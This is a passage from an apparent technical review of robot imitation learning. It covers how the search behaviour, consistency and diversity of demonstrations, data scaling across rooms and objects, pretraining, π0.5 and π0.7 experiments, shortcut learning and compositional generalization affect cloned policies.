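*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer team, shows the guessing directly in a robot experiment. A block lay outside the robot's initial view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. When operators could see the block and reached straight for it, the trained policy chose the correct hand in 50 per cent of 30 trials, the rate expected by chance. The rate was similar (53 per cent) when operators saw only the robot's view but already knew where the block was. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the policy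 chose correctly every time. It completed the whole task in 60 per cent of trials, against 33 and 40 per cent for the other two methods.

*PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) supports this with a much larger comparison. A virtual robot had to find an object, such as a bed, in an unfamiliar house. Three policies each learned from about 12 million steps of demonstrations. The policy cloned from 240,000 shortest paths, which a program had computed from a map, succeeded 6.4 per cent of the time. The one cloned from 70,000 runs of a program that explored each house systematically succeeded 44.9 per cent of the time, and the one cloned from 77,000 searches by people who saw only the robot's camera view succeeded 64.1 per cent of the time. *Habitat-Web* (2022), an earlier study of the same kind of task, also describes a shortest path as "inimitable". Adding more runs of the exploration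 program did not help. Unlike that program, people search in likely places.

That is too strong as a general rule. *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent only on shortest paths, and it still explored new environments and turned back when necessary. One possible explanation is that when the agent's first guess fails, it ends up somewhere that resembles the start of another demonstration and guesses again. With enough varied starting points, a series of confident guesses could work as a search. But repeated guessing would be a poor way to detect fruit that is ripe on the side facing the camera and green behind. In a similar example from *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), the robot should inspect doubtful fruit from all sides, but no demonstration includes an inspection.

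### Cloned shortest paths against trial and error

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compared cloning with reinforcement learning on a simpler navigation task, in which the agent always knows the direction and distance of its goal. Both agents trained in four simulated buildings, with 2,000 start-goal pairs in each. One agent cloned the shortest paths, while the other learned by trial and error with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

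On the training pairs, the clone reached the goal about 96 per cent of the time and took shorter routes than the PPO agent. The PPO agent did better on new pairs in the same buildings, where it succeeded 96.75 per cent of the time, and in 14 new buildings.

Song then gave the clone another 2,000 shortest paths per building. The clone nearly caught up with the PPO agent on a measure that gives less credit for longer routes, so that a route twice as long as necessary counts half, but its plain success rate remained well below the PPO agent's. When the clone reached the goal, it had taken the shortest path, whereas the PPO agent often took a longer one.

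Song attributes this to stitching, in which reinforcement learning joins fragments of old runs, mostly failed ones, into routes the agent has never taken as a whole. The mechanism would be temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimated value of a situation from the estimated value of the next one, so information can pass from one run to another where they meet. Song expects the advantage to persist even over imitation learning from infinitely many optimal demonstrations.

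The experiments don't establish this. The formulas Song gives for PPO use the total reward from each complete run instead of temporal-difference updates. Practical versions of PPO often mix in some temporal-difference updating, but Song did not vary the amount. The PPO agent also received a reward, computed from a map, at every step that brought it closer to the goal, and it failed completely without that reward. It therefore had guidance in every situation it reached, much as DAgger provides, while the clone had guidance only along shortest paths. Doubling the number of shortest-path demonstrations adds almost no examples of recovery. A clone that succeeds only when it never strays from those paths would produce the pattern Song observed.

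The prediction about infinite data is also doubtful, at least in the training buildings. The agent there chooses among four discrete actions and can learn the layouts, so a large enough network with enough demonstrations should match a planner that never fails. The gap could persist in new buildings, but the reason would be that the planner has a map the learner lacks.

Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, tested the mechanism directly in a grid world where agents carry boxes to target squares. Methods that learn only from the results of complete runs also combined experience in new ways. A temporal-difference method had an advantage in one set-up, but its success on new combinations there fell from nearly perfect with one box to zero with four. Enlarging the network narrowed the gap between training and test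 performance more than changing the method did. Results from a simple grid may not apply to photorealistic buildings, but these make it unlikely that temporal-difference learning alone explains Song's gap. Song's advice to train clones on imperfect runs as well doesn't depend on what caused the gap.

### When demonstrators disagree

Even if searching and mistakes are useful, *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) argues against making demonstrations as varied as possible. It distinguishes the variety of situations in a dataset from the consistency of the actions taken in them. If three demonstrators act differently in the same situation, three examples are too few to learn what any of them would do next. As in the quadratic bound, early disagreements between clone and demonstrator do the most damage.

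To test this, they widened the range of demonstrated situations by the same amount in two ways. External random disturbances often helped the clone, but stopped helping once they spread a small dataset too thinly. With few demonstrations, random variation in the demonstrator's own recorded actions did much worse than external disturbances.

Human data showed a similar pattern. On a simulated task in which an arm fits a square nut over a peg, 100 demonstrations from the better operators in a mixed group gave a success rate of 36 per cent. Another 100 from middling operators gave 12 per cent, and 100 from the worst gave 2 per cent. The variety of situations did not predict these results. The team's measure of inconsistency predicted them only partly, since the worst operators scored about the same on it as the best. The team suspects that this measure, which is calculated one step at a time,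 missed differences in how operators grasped the nut.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Entropy*, varied one kind of diversity in isolation: the shape of the arm's path to an object. They summarised it as

G = ln d + ln V

where d is the effective number of independent ways in which the paths differ and V is their total variance, after corrections for where the object is and how far away the arm starts. In simulation, a program sent the arm through a randomly chosen point on a circle above the target, and a wider circle gave more varied paths. Success typically rose with variety and then fell. The best amount of variety was smaller for larger datasets and easier tasks. For π0.5, which had already trained on a large amount of other robot data, more variety made things worse throughout.

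On a real robot arm, with 100 demonstrations at each of five levels of variety, stacking cubes worked best at an intermediate level. Putting a toy in a basket and opening a drawer worked best with the least variety.

Differences between operators can hinder learning even when nobody makes a mistake. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that a greater variety of tasks helped more than extra demonstrations of each task, but that differences in operators' speed made learning harder. Correcting for speed improved the policies substantially.

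### Telling search from noise

In Luo and colleagues' simulation, the waypoint is random and nothing in the scene indicates whether the arm will approach from the left or the right, so the learner can only guess or compromise. A blindfolded player also takes many different routes, but each turn follows from what the player has already found. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) uses a similar distinction to score demonstrations. The score rises with the variety of actions across the dataset and falls with their unpredictability in any given situation. Training only on high-scoring demonstrations improved results on the robomimic benchmark by 5 to 10 per cent.

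Mutual information between situations and actions can be high even when the I in Zisselman and colleagues' bound is low, because I measures how much the actions depend on the particular task. A good search has both, since it responds to what is in view and follows the same rule in every maze.

Whether a search looks predictable also depends on the learner's memory. A person who can't see the hole may turn the peg left, find that it doesn't fit, and turn it right from the same position. To a policy that receives only the current image, these are contradictory examples. A policy that also remembers the failed attempt can learn to turn right after turning left has failed. A consistency score that ignores history could therefore reject the demonstrations that helped in the peg experiment.

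Other extra movements are caused by the equipment. When the video lags, for instance, the operator overshoots and has to come back. The Maniformer team replaced up to 80 of 100 demonstrations with ones that contained pauses and detours. The trained policies smoothed out some of the jerkiness but kept about 90 per cent of the added path length, and the task took 29 per cent longer. The team recommends fixing the equipment that causes such detours, but keeping movements made to gather information.

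Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, handle inconsistency during training instead. Their method assumes that all the demonstrators were trying to convey the same policy, and it may replace each recorded action with a nearby one if this makes the overall policy simpler. This is appropriate when a person aims at an air hockey puck and misses. It could also remove a small probing movement that a blindfolded demonstrator made on purpose, so the permitted distance between recorded and replacement actions has to be smaller than the movements that matter.

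## Household robots: how many rooms and objects are enough

A household robot has to work in rooms and with objects that were not in its demonstrations. The theoretical guarantees assume an unchanged environment, so experiments are needed to find out how many rooms and objects the demonstrations must include.

Lin, Hu and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how many rooms and objects the training data needs to cover in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations and tested the resulting policies in more than 15,000 rollouts on a real robot arm.

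### Varying rooms, objects and repetitions separately

No existing dataset showed a single task in enough rooms, so the team collected its own data with a hand-held gripper. A person carries the gripper from room to room and does the task with it, and software works out the gripper's path from camera video. About 90 per cent of the recordings were usable.

Most of the experiments used two tasks. In one, the robot picks up a bottle, tilts it over a mug and puts it down on a red coaster. The bottle's cap stayed on during tests. In the other, the robot picks up a computer mouse and places it facing forwards on a mouse pad. Each policy was a diffusion policy trained on only one task.

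For each task, the team built three datasets: 32 objects in one room, one object in 32 rooms, and 32 rooms with a different object in each. "Object" here means everything the task needs, such as a bottle and its mug. They recorded 120 demonstrations for each object, room or room-object pair. They trained 21 policies from each dataset, varying the number of objects, rooms or pairs from 1 to 32 and the fraction of demonstrations used.

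The tests always used new rooms, new objects or both. Each policy made 40 attempts, and a tester awarded up to three points for each step, so a robot that picked up the mouse but dropped it beside the pad still earned some points. A policy's score is the share of the available points it earned. To keep the comparison fair, the team shuffled the order of the policies, didn't tell the tester which one was running, and used the same starting positions for all of them.

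The scores show what happens when about 450 demonstrations cover more and more room-object pairs:

| Pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Pouring | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

On the mouse task, the score more than doubled without any extra demonstrations. Collecting more demonstrations per pair helped much less. Training on about 1,800 demonstrations from 16 pairs gave scores of 0.76 on pouring and 0.79 on the mouse task, no better than training on 450 from 32 pairs.

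Another dataset had over 6,400 demonstrations from 16 rooms with four objects in each, but scores levelled off at about 800 demonstrations. Having several objects in each room helped when there were few rooms but made almost no difference with 16. Lin and colleagues recommend visiting as many rooms as possible, with one object in each and 50 demonstrations per room.

They then applied this recipe to two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data for both in one afternoon. With 32 room-object pairs and roughly 50 demonstrations per pair, the robot succeeded in 85 to 92.5 per cent of attempts across the four tasks, in eight new rooms with new objects. Some rooms were harder than others, and in one the robot poured successfully in only two of five attempts.

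The counts of rooms and objects leave out some of the variation in the demonstrations. The collectors started each one with the gripper at a different height and angle, because policies trained without this variation worked only from certain positions. This probably added some local coverage. The collectors also agreed on how to do each task and how long to take, which would have reduced the disagreements between demonstrators that hurt the policies in Belkhale and colleagues' tests.

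### A power law fitted to six points

Lin and colleagues found that the shortfall from a perfect score followed a power law in the number of objects, rooms or pairs. For the mouse task in new rooms with new objects, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of their scores gives

1 − S ≈ 1.26 N^(−0.68)

where S is the score and N the number of training pairs. Each doubling of N removes about 38 per cent of the remaining shortfall. Setting the shortfall to 0.01 gives their projection that a score of 0.99 would need 1,191 pairs, which they left for others to test. The number of demonstrations showed no such clear relationship when the rooms and objects stayed the same.

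The line is fitted to only six data points, for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pairs, and the projection depends heavily on which of them are included. Leaving out the largest dataset raises it from 1,191 pairs to about 9,700, while using only the three largest lowers it to about 175. The formula also assumes that the shortfall can shrink to zero. If 2 per cent of the available score were out of reach for some other reason, such as a gripper that slips, no number of rooms would bring the score to 0.99. The team considered adding a minimum shortfall to the formula but judged that six data points could not support another parameter.

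Other work also finds diminishing returns, though not always at the same rate. According to *Teach and Grow* (2026), a meta-analysis of many robot-learning studies found roughly power-law improvement with data, model size and computing power. In simulation, *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained a policy on 17 basic kitchen tasks and tested it in ten new kitchens. Going from 5 training kitchens to 25 raised average success from 29.6 to 39.6 per cent, but 2,500 kitchens raised it only to 44.7 per cent. Under the mouse-task formula, that last hundredfold increase would remove about 96 per cent of the shortfall, but here it removed 8 per cent of the failures. One reason may be that the 2,500 kitchens combine 50 layouts with 50 visual styles, so they differ from each other less than 2,500 real kitchens would.

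### The same demonstrations with a different encoder

So far, these results fit the view that imitation generalises when the demonstrations are varied enough. Lin and colleagues also ran a test in which they kept the demonstrations fixed and varied the visual encoder, the part of the network that turns the camera image into a representation. All the policies in this test learned to pour from the same half of the demonstrations from 32 pairs, about 1,800 in total.

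The usual encoder was a large version of DINOv2, a network already trained to represent images using a large collection of unlabelled pictures. Fine-tuning continues that training on the robot data. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, while a method called LoRA takes less computation but restricts the adjustment.

| How the large encoder learned | Score in new rooms |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, then fully fine-tuned | 0.90 |
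| Pretrained, then adjusted with LoRA | 0.72 |
| Trained from scratch on the demonstrations | 0.03 |
| Pretrained, then frozen | 0.00 |

The policy trained from scratch had the same 32 rooms and bottles in its demonstrations but almost never earned a point, so variety in the demonstrations does not by itself explain the high scores. Whether a new kitchen counts as close to the training kitchens depends on the network's representation. Lin and colleagues attribute DINOv2's advantage to features that capture scene layout and object boundaries.

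The frozen encoder's score shows that those features alone were not enough either. Gao and colleagues note in their survey that detailed visual features may pick out a handle without showing which grasps are feasible. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can adapt the encoding to what the hand has to do.

Other versions of the test also suggest that the encoder matters. The score rose from 0.66 with a small pretrained encoder to 0.81 with a medium one and 0.90 with the large one. Enlarging the part of the network that generates the actions did not help, with scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83 for the small, medium and large versions.

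However, the test measured scores only in new rooms. A score of zero there could mean that the policy never learned to pour, or that it could pour only in its training rooms. The whole policy has close to 400 million parameters, so 1,800 demonstrations may have been too few to train the network from scratch. A smaller encoder, or data from thousands of rooms, might have done better without pretraining. The comparison covers one task and one family of encoders, so it shows that 32 varied pairs were not enough for this network without pretraining, but not that variety could never replace pretraining.

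Ranking the two fine-tuning methods by prediction error on human demonstrations would have given the wrong order, as it did for the driving policies. LoRA had a lower error than full fine-tuning on demonstrations from the test rooms (0.0049 against 0.0060), but it scored worse on the robot.

### From one task to whole homes

Each of these policies does one short task. To tidy a kitchen, a robot must do many tasks and also decide which comes next. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, acknowledged that its first general model, π0, and other recent models had been tested mainly in surroundings similar to those in their training data. The company designed π0.5 to work in homes that were not in its training data.

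π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, which means that it started as a network trained on images and text from the web and then learned to output robot actions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained it on about 400 hours of data from two-armed robots on wheels, doing housework in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from elsewhere: robot arms fixed in place in other homes, robots in laboratories, captioned images and questions about pictures from the web, and written labels for the steps of a task.

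When π0.5 runs, it first writes down the next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces an action chunk for that step. If o is the observation, c the person's command, g the next step and a the chunk, the model computes

π(a, g | o, c) = π(g | o, c) · π(a | o, g)

The command affects the chunk only through the choice of step. The model can therefore learn to pick up a plate from demonstrations of any job in which a robot did so, and examples without any robot movement can help it choose the step.

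Black and colleagues tested the robot in three real homes that were not in the training data. It put dishes in the sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, with ten trials of each task. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes, and the robot was consistently successful in every home. Scoring again gave partial credit, so putting half the dishes in the sink would count as about 50 per cent.

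To find out how many homes this takes, the team trained versions of the model on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. All versions trained on the same number of distinct examples, so those with more locations had fewer examples from each. Average performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations performed about as well as a control model whose training data included the test rooms.

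For these tasks, training data from about a hundred homes closed most of the performance gap caused by having no data from the test room. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) reports a similar result for robots navigating unfamiliar sites. A policy trained on large amounts of data from other places performed almost as well as one that also had data from the test sites.

Training on data from more homes also made π0.5 better at picking up the object a person had named. Performance improved faster for familiar kinds of object than for kinds absent from the robot data, such as funnels and pill bottles. Each home adds both new rooms and new objects, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

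Two further controls tested whether covering the rooms is enough. Each trained a model without the earlier training on other robots and other sources. One used the wheeled-robot data from all 104 locations, and the other used data from the test rooms. Both models did much worse than those with the full training. Even with demonstrations from the room it was working in, a robot needed the other data to do well. As with the encoder test, part of the reason may be that a large network needs a lot of data.

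### What the other data contributed

Black and colleagues retrained π0.5 with one source left out at a time. They measured progress on four household jobs, and separately how well the robot picked up named objects:

| Data left out | Household jobs | Named objects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed arms in many homes | much worse | much worse |
| Robots in laboratories | much worse | much worse |
| Captions, questions and object locations from the web | no significant difference | much worse for unfamiliar kinds of object |

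The web data contains no robot actions, so it can't have taught the robot new movements or recoveries. It helped where the robot had to recognise something that no robot demonstration showed, as the representation explanation predicts. Without the web data, the robot also did worse at putting items in a drawer, a task that involves a broad range of objects.

The effects of the two kinds of robot data are harder to interpret. Leaving out the data from the fixed arms removes many homes, another type of robot and a great deal of data all at once. The laboratory data mostly shows simple tabletops, so its benefit probably came more from varied tasks than from varied rooms, but it also included a large public collection of data from other laboratories.

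Performance also fell significantly without a small set of spoken-style instructions, which made up about 11 per cent of the wheeled-robot data for choosing steps. To collect them, people told the robot which step to do next while the learned policy carried out each step. People were therefore choosing steps in situations that the policy itself had reached, much as in DAgger, though the team didn't test whether this was why the instructions helped.

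Training the model to predict the next step from labels improved its behaviour even when it didn't write down any steps at run time, presumably by changing its representations. A version that trained on the labels but acted directly on the command came second only to the full model, ahead of a version in which a human expert chose every step. A version that never trained on the labels did much worse.

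### Which variety is worth collecting

*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* compared three datasets, each containing a tenth of AgiBot World, which has over a million demonstrations by one type of robot. Each model trained on one dataset and then received the same further training on four test tasks, including pouring water and making a sandwich.

| How the team chose the tenth | Average score |
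|---|---|
| Everything from a tenth of the settings | 0.33 |
| Everything from the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the test | 0.36 |
| A tenth of the demonstrations of every task | 0.46 |

The last sample did best even though only 59 per cent of its demonstrations contained the skills needed for the test, compared with 71 per cent for the hand-picked tasks. In tests with new objects and surroundings, losing variety in settings lowered the score by 0.13 points, and losing variety in tasks lowered it by 0.08.

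Once the data was varied, adding more demonstrations kept improving the average score, but slowly. The score was 0.28 without the preliminary training, 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. In the team's fit, the shortfall is proportional to the number of demonstrations raised to the power −0.08. At that rate, halving the shortfall would take several thousand times as many demonstrations, whereas the mouse-task formula requires fewer than three times as many room-object pairs. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for demonstrations of many tasks and the second is for new rooms and objects in a single task.

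The same study found that the training data did not need to come from a variety of robots. It compared a model trained on AgiBot World with one trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection from 22 types of robot, including those used in the tests. Both models then trained on demonstrations from a test robot. With 125 demonstrations per simulated task, the Open X-Embodiment model was slightly ahead. With 250 they were level, and with more the AgiBot model was better. On a real two-armed robot, the AgiBot model also did better on four of five tasks.

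This result is consistent with π0.5's if a wider range of situations and tasks helps and the number of robot types matters little in itself. π0.5 got much worse without data from other robots, but that data also covered other homes and other tasks, and π0.5 had only 400 hours of data from wheeled robots. The AgiBot model already had a million demonstrations in over 100 settings.

More varied data can even reduce performance. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* cites the case of OpenVLA, which improved when its developers left out DROID, a dataset gathered in 564 scenes to increase variety.

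### Shortcuts between separate datasets

Variety across a dataset can fail to help if each part of the data varies too little. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, which has over a million demonstrations but consists of many smaller datasets from different laboratories. The images within each dataset look much alike, and the datasets barely overlap. Three general robot policies trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three went to pick up a can of cola instead, a task that appears only in a different part of the data. They apparently chose the task based on how the scene looked.

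The size of this temptation can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose a dataset is an equal mixture of two smaller ones that share no tasks and no camera viewpoints. Let u be the task and v the viewpoint, and suppose that within each smaller dataset they vary independently. The viewpoint then shows which dataset an image came from, which is worth one bit of information about the task. The entropy of the tasks, which measures their variety in bits, is one bit for the choice of dataset plus the average entropy within the two, and the same goes for the viewpoints. As a share of the average of these two entropies, the information that task and viewpoint have in common is

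2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of the tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets. If each dataset has a single task and a single viewpoint, C is 0 and the share is 1, so the viewpoint predicts the task perfectly. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the share falls to a third. But the viewpoint still rules out half of the tasks. To remove the link completely, the datasets need to have tasks and viewpoints in common.

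Xing and colleagues tested this on a real arm with π0, a model already trained on a lot of robot data. They fine-tuned it on one object recorded from viewpoint A and another recorded from viewpoint B, then asked it for each object from the other viewpoint. It succeeded 20 per cent of the time and often went for the wrong object. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75 per cent and stopped it going for the wrong object, although the new data never showed either of the original objects from its missing viewpoint. Using software to generate the missing views instead raised success to 55 per cent.

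In simulation, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten, with a separate one for each task, reduced success on new combinations to zero. A dataset collected in fifty kitchens could have the same problem if the robot did a different task in each. π0's failure also shows that a model can still learn a shortcut from its fine-tuning data after extensive pretraining.

### Mixed-quality data and newer models

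Large collections also mix good and bad demonstrations. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to π0.5 with about five billion parameters that can use several seconds of past images. Its training data includes clumsy demonstrations, failures and rollouts of earlier models. Each recording has labels for its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When operators run the robot, they request top quality, high speed and no mistakes.

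To test the labels, the team sorted its laundry-folding demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30 per cent, 50 per cent, 80 per cent and all of the data, with and without labels. Without labels, adding the worse demonstrations could make the model worse, but with them it kept improving as the dataset grew. The network can use the labels to learn which differences between demonstrators reflect skill, so it doesn't have to blend good folding with bad.

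π0.7 also did worse at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, especially in successes per hour, when it was trained without rollouts of earlier models. Ai and colleagues think that such data makes the model more robust because it covers more of the situations that can arise in a task, which is also why recoveries should help. But some of the rollouts came from specialised models trained by reinforcement learning, so the improvement may also have come simply from copying better demonstrators.

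Another comparison tested the effect of variety while holding the amount of data constant. One model trained without the 20 per cent of robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another trained without a random 20 per cent. The model without the most varied data did much worse on short tasks for which the team had collected no data. This result, from a much larger mixture of data, agrees with those from AgiBot World.

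π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than π0.5 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms. It could also fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, although all its folding data came from other, mostly lighter robots. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced operators who had also never folded a shirt with those arms. The robot gripped the cloth from straight above, while operators of the lighter robots often tilted the gripper, so it wasn't just repeating the recorded movements.

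π0.7 could sometimes follow instructions that went against the patterns in its demonstrations. The demonstrations showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the other way. π0.7 succeeded at the reverse task only with help from a second model, which generated pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. That model had learned from web images and videos, so here too data without robot actions supplied something the demonstrations lacked.

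π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks in its training data, and between 60 and 80 per cent of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside developers, who can fine-tune them on their own data.

It is hard to know how much the new tasks differ from those in the training data. π0.7 cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer when a person talked it through the steps. Nobody had collected robot data for this task, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in public datasets. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is so large and varied that they can't say definitively which tasks it contains.

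## New combinations of familiar elements

π0.7's developers could not say for certain which tasks were new to the model. Researchers can avoid that uncertainty by building a smaller dataset that contains every element of a task but leaves out chosen combinations. Tests on the missing combinations help assess the idea that imitation works because demonstrations are varied, since combinations multiply much faster than anyone can record them.

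### What 46 examples can cover

Suppose a kitchen task can vary in five ways: the object, its position, the container, the table height and the table surface. If each factor has ten possible values, there are 100,000 combinations. Changing one factor at a time from a base case shows every value in 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 examples. Showing every pair of values from different factors takes at least 100 examples, because any two factors have 100 pairs between them and each example shows only one of those pairs.

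Forty-six demonstrations would be far too few for a learner that only interpolated between neighbouring examples. In 59 per cent of the combinations, all five factors differ from the base case, so even the closest demonstration matches only one of the five values. Recording 10,000 different combinations would still leave 90 per cent of them unrecorded.

The 46 examples are enough if two conditions hold. The factors must affect the right action separately, so that the effect of changing one doesn't depend on the others. In the simplest case the effects add up. Writing b for the base case and a(f) for the right action in case f,

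a(f) = a(b) + Σᵢ [a(b with factor i changed to fᵢ) − a(b)]

Every term on the right appears in one of the 46 demonstrations. Some factors satisfy this condition easily. The table's surface, for example, shouldn't change the action, so its term is zero.

Other factors interact. Suppose the policy outputs how far the arm should extend from its shoulder. In the base case the object is 15 centimetres away horizontally and 20 centimetres down, so the right distance is √(15² + 20²) = 25 centimetres. Moving the object out to 48 centimetres raises the distance to 52, and instead lowering the table so that the object is 36 centimetres down raises it to 39. Adding both increases to the base gives 25 + 27 + 14 = 66, but the right distance when both factors change is 60, so the gripper would overshoot by 6 centimetres. If the policy instead output the hand's horizontal and vertical position, each factor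 would change only one of the two numbers, and adding the changes would give the right answer.

The learner must also encode the factors separately. In the 46 examples, the object is always in its base position when the table is marble. A network could therefore learn to reach for the base position whenever it sees a marble table. This rule fits every demonstration but fails when the object is elsewhere on a marble table. Whether the network learns it depends on its architecture, its training and what it learned beforehand.

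The situations that matter may be far fewer than those that can be counted. Most surfaces make no difference to the movement, and two tables a centimetre apart in height need almost the same one. This could be why 32 room-object pairs were enough for good results in new rooms, and it is a good argument for the view that variety explains everything. But the argument counts a marble table and a wooden one as the same situation, and the learner treats them as the same only if it represents them similarly.

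### Choosing which combinations to record

In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of choosing combinations. Their L pattern changes one factor at a time from the base case, as above. Stair also changes one factor at a time but keeps each change when making the next, so the demonstrations move steadily away from the base case. Diagonal changes every factor at once and never reuses a value. With ten values per factor, L and Stair both cover 19 of the 100 possible pairs of values for any two factors, but every pair in L includes a base value.

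In a simulator, a program demonstrated how to pick up and place an object. When two factors varied, all three patterns did nearly as well with 20 changes to the scene as full coverage did with 100. When five factors varied, success was lower, and only Stair did substantially better than choosing combinations at random. Stair was also the only pattern that improved much when the dataset grew from 500 to 1,000 demonstrations.

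The team then had people teach a real arm to put a fork in a container. Five factors had four values each, which makes 1,024 combinations, and each pattern used 16 of them with ten demonstrations apiece. Some policies also trained on BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot demonstrations. The tests covered new pairs of values in the same kitchen, and then two new kitchens:

| Training data | New pairs, same kitchen | New kitchens |
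|---|---|---|
| L and BridgeData V2 | 59 of 90 | 24 of 40 |
| L alone | 28 of 90 | 11 of 40 |
| Stair and BridgeData V2 | not tested | 31 of 40 |
| Stair alone | not tested | 0 of 40 |
| Base case only and BridgeData V2 | 22 of 90 | 1 of 40 |

Every row has the same number of new demonstrations, so the large differences between rows come from the variety of those demonstrations and the earlier robot data, neither of which was enough alone.

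Each pair that included the type of fork worked in 8 of 9 cases, probably because the forks needed similar grasps. The worst pair was the fork's position and the table's height, which worked in 2 of 9. Gao and colleagues suggest that both factors change the grasp, so a new combination of position and height needs a movement that nobody demonstrated. They recommend recording more combinations of such physical factors.

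Pretraining on images alone did not help. On 27 of the new pairs, a policy with the frozen image encoder R3M succeeded twice, and one with the frozen encoder VC-1 never succeeded. A policy trained from scratch succeeded 5 times, and one trained with BridgeData V2 succeeded 15 times. The arm also moved more jerkily with the frozen encoders than when the whole network was trained on robot data.

Varying some factors can also make a policy worse at handling others. When the team put unfamiliar objects on the counter, policies trained from scratch on L or Stair succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts, while one trained only on the base case succeeded in all 15. Adding BridgeData V2 removed the difference. In a preliminary test, the variety in the fork data did not carry over to taking the fork out again, which the team had demonstrated only in the base case.

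### When pairs are enough

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested pair coverage directly. A simulated robot had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. A set of 16 tasks can include every object-container, object-button and container-button pair exactly once. Policies trained on such a set succeeded on 78.2 per cent of the other 48 tasks, and policies trained on all 64 succeeded on 78.6 per cent overall.

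The smallest set of tasks that includes every object, container and button has four, with the first of each in one task, the second of each in the next, and so on. Policies trained on these four did them well but succeeded only 0.4 per cent of the time on the other 60. Fine-tuning with a single demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised that figure to 54.7 per cent. The 60 tasks were no longer new by then, but a policy trained from scratch learned much less from the same small amount of data. Wang and colleagues conclude that the original policies already had the skills but had not learned to use the instruction to choose between them.

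Their theory explains less than the experiments show. It limits how much the loss can rise on new combinations by adding up mismatches between training and testing, including differences in which values occur together. If the tests sample all 64 tasks equally, this mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 2, falls only from 1.875 for the four-task set to 1.5 for the 16-task set, while the success rate rises from almost zero to 78 per cent. Most of the improvement must come from how the network extends what it learned from the pairs it saw, which the bound does not describe.

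In another task, the factors depended on each other. The robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the container for the second, so the right place for the first object depended on a later part of the instruction. Policies trained on 12 tasks succeeded more often on new tasks when those 12 included more pairings of the first object with the second container.

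Separating the factors of a task helps only when they are independent. A policy that received only the current step of the instruction combined independent steps well, even with sparse data. But in the two-container task, the current step did not specify which container to avoid, so more data could not help.

### New mixtures of traffic and troops

In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of test to situations instead of instructions. A simulated car had to drive round a roundabout with four other vehicles, which were all cars or all bicycles in training and a mixture of the two in testing. If each vehicle is counted separately, training covered 2 of the 16 possible arrangements and testing covered the other 14.

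The learner, a diffusion model, generated a short plan of future situations and actions. It copied successful runs of a program trained by reinforcement learning. It received each vehicle's type as a separate input. In mixed traffic it had almost half as many crashes as the alternatives, which included plain cloning and reinforcement learning.

The researchers also used StarCraft battles, training on teams of a single unit type and testing on mixed teams. The reinforcement learning program's success rate fell by 33.3 per cent with three units a side and by 55.2 per cent with five. Letting the diffusion model control just one of the units improved the success rate by 16.7 per cent with three units a side and by 23.1 per cent with five.

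Part of this advantage came from giving the model the elements explicitly. In a maze, a version that received three waypoints could follow new routes, while a version without them failed when the start and end were new. But supplying the elements separately isn't always enough. Wang and colleagues' policies received each part of the instruction separately and still failed after training on four tasks. Duan and colleagues report that their model has difficulty with elements it has never seen. Their proof that diffusion models favour valid new combinations assumes that those combinations lie on a flat surface within the space of all situations, and they acknowledge that their trained models may not meet the proof's assumptions.

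### Large robot models still choose the familiar task

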